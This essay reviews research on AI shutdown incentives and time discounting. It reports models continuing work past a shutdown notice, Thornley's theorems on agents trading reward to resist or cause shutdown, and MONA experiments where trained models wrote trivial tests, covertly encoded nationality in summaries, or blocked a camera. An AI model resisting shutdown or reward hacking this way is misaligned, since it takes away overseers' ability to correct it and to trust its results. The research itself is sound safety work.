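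Direct tests on language models so far provide little evidence about the effect of horizon length. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved math problems and learned partway through that a shutdown was coming. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept working past the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut these rates to 2%, 0% and 72%, respectively. The experiment did not compare shorter and longer horizons, and having a task to finish is reason enough for the models to continue.

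### Paying now to influence a later shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a theorem about a single agent and doesn't rely on counting. In his example, the agent's goal is to discover facts. It would rather find none today and 101 tomorrow than 50 today and none tomorrow, which takes only modest patience. It also doesn't care whether it shuts down tomorrow or spends tomorrow finding nothing and then shuts down. It therefore prefers "none today, 101 tomorrow" to "50 today, then shutdown", so it would give up 50 facts to stay on for another day.

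The theorem makes four assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- A preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Preferences are transitive.
- They are complete, so the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same shutdown date.

The agent must also be patient enough, in a particular case, to give up an amount e now for some multiple of e later, and to refuse an extra e now if that meant losing some other multiple of e later. Thornley proves that the agent would then sacrifice e either to prevent a later shutdown and get the improved future, or to cause a shutdown and avoid the worsened one. The smaller the multiples it requires, the more it will sacrifice to secure a given later gain or avoid a given later loss.

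With discounting, it is easy to calculate how much immediate reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step forever if it stays on, starting at the next step, and 0 if it is shut down. Staying on is then worth γ/(1 − γ), so the agent would give up as much as 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. Under the long-run average or the catching-up criterion, it would give up any finite amount, just as it would give up 1,000,000 now for 0.001 at every later step.

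A more patient agent has a stronger preference for staying on if it expects gains, and for shutting down if it expects losses. An agent that expected to lose 1 per step would give up as much reward to be switched off as one that expected to gain 1 per step would give up to stay on. This matters for Thorstad's objection to another of Thornley's theorems, under which an agent that prefers to stay on will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent can learn from a shutdown request that its plans are harmful. If the request raises the probability that staying on loses 1 per step to p, and staying on otherwise gains 1 per step, then staying on is worth (1 − 2p)γ/(1 − γ). When p is above 1/2, the agent prefers to shut down, and this preference is stronger the more patient it is. But this reasoning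 applies only if the agent counts harm to people as a loss, and the shutdown problem is most serious for agents that do not.

The theorem also concerns preferences between histories, so it doesn't establish whether an agent could influence its shutdown without giving up more than it is willing to. Thornley considers training agents to be impatient, so that interfering with the shutdown button always loses them more than it gains them. But an agent has to be patient to be useful on long tasks.

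He is also exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between histories of different lengths. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on small grids to behave this way. The agents chose at random among the available lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each. Thorstad objects that this can be very wasteful. If a short run allows one coin and a longer run allows 100, such an agent still picks the short run half the time and averages 50.5 coins.

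### Training on one step at a time

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to shorten the training horizon without making the agent's behavior short-sighted. Training adjusts each action according to that step's reward alone, as if γ were 0, but the reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn long plans that the overseer understands and approves of, but it gains nothing from setting up a reward that only it can foresee.

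The method targets "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well on those tests and badly on a separate, better set. With MONA training, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate set.

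In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. In one case it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the model's accuracy.

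The third experiment varied the horizon. An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. The agent can earn this reward twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the job as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job at all, so the safe range of horizons had a lower limit as well as an upper one.

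None of these experiments involved shutdown. They are relevant because under MONA, an agent gains nothing in training from the rewards it would collect by staying on, though it can still gain from misleading the overseer about the current step. This protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the summaries began to encode nationality again.

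The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a blunder. They advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think people can still detect and correct reward hacking. They present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

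### Do language models have a discount rate?

Nobody sets γ for a language model's choices between sooner and later rewards, so researchers have tried to infer it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. An agent can be perfectly coherent at any γ, so coherence alone doesn't determine how patient a model is.

The usual design for measuring how a model weighs delayed rewards comes from behavioral economics. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives a model pairs of options, each with a reward and a delay, and makes it choose one. The analysis treats an option's value as its reward times a weight λ(t) that depends on the delay t. The researcher then fits a curve for λ to many choices and checks whether the curve stays the same in different contexts.

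A single series of choices can fit very different discount functions. In a sample exchange from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chooses between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller or equal amount in one week. It takes the earlier money at 17 cents and switches to the later money at 16. If its discounting is geometric, γ is between about 0.93 and 0.95 per week, and a dollar in a year is worth 2 to 6 cents today. If its discounting is instead hyperbolic, with the common form λ(t) = 1/(1 + kt), that dollar is worth 17 to 24 cents. Distinguishing between the two requires choices with other delays.

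The model's explanation for its switch was that people tend to discount hyperbolically. It may therefore have been imitating descriptions of human choices, in which case its answers don't show what it would do with a reward of its own. Forced choices are also designed to separate preference from effort, attention and planning, all of which an agent needs on a long task. A model that prefers 20 cents next month to 16 cents next week might still give up early on a month-long project, or resist an interruption to it.
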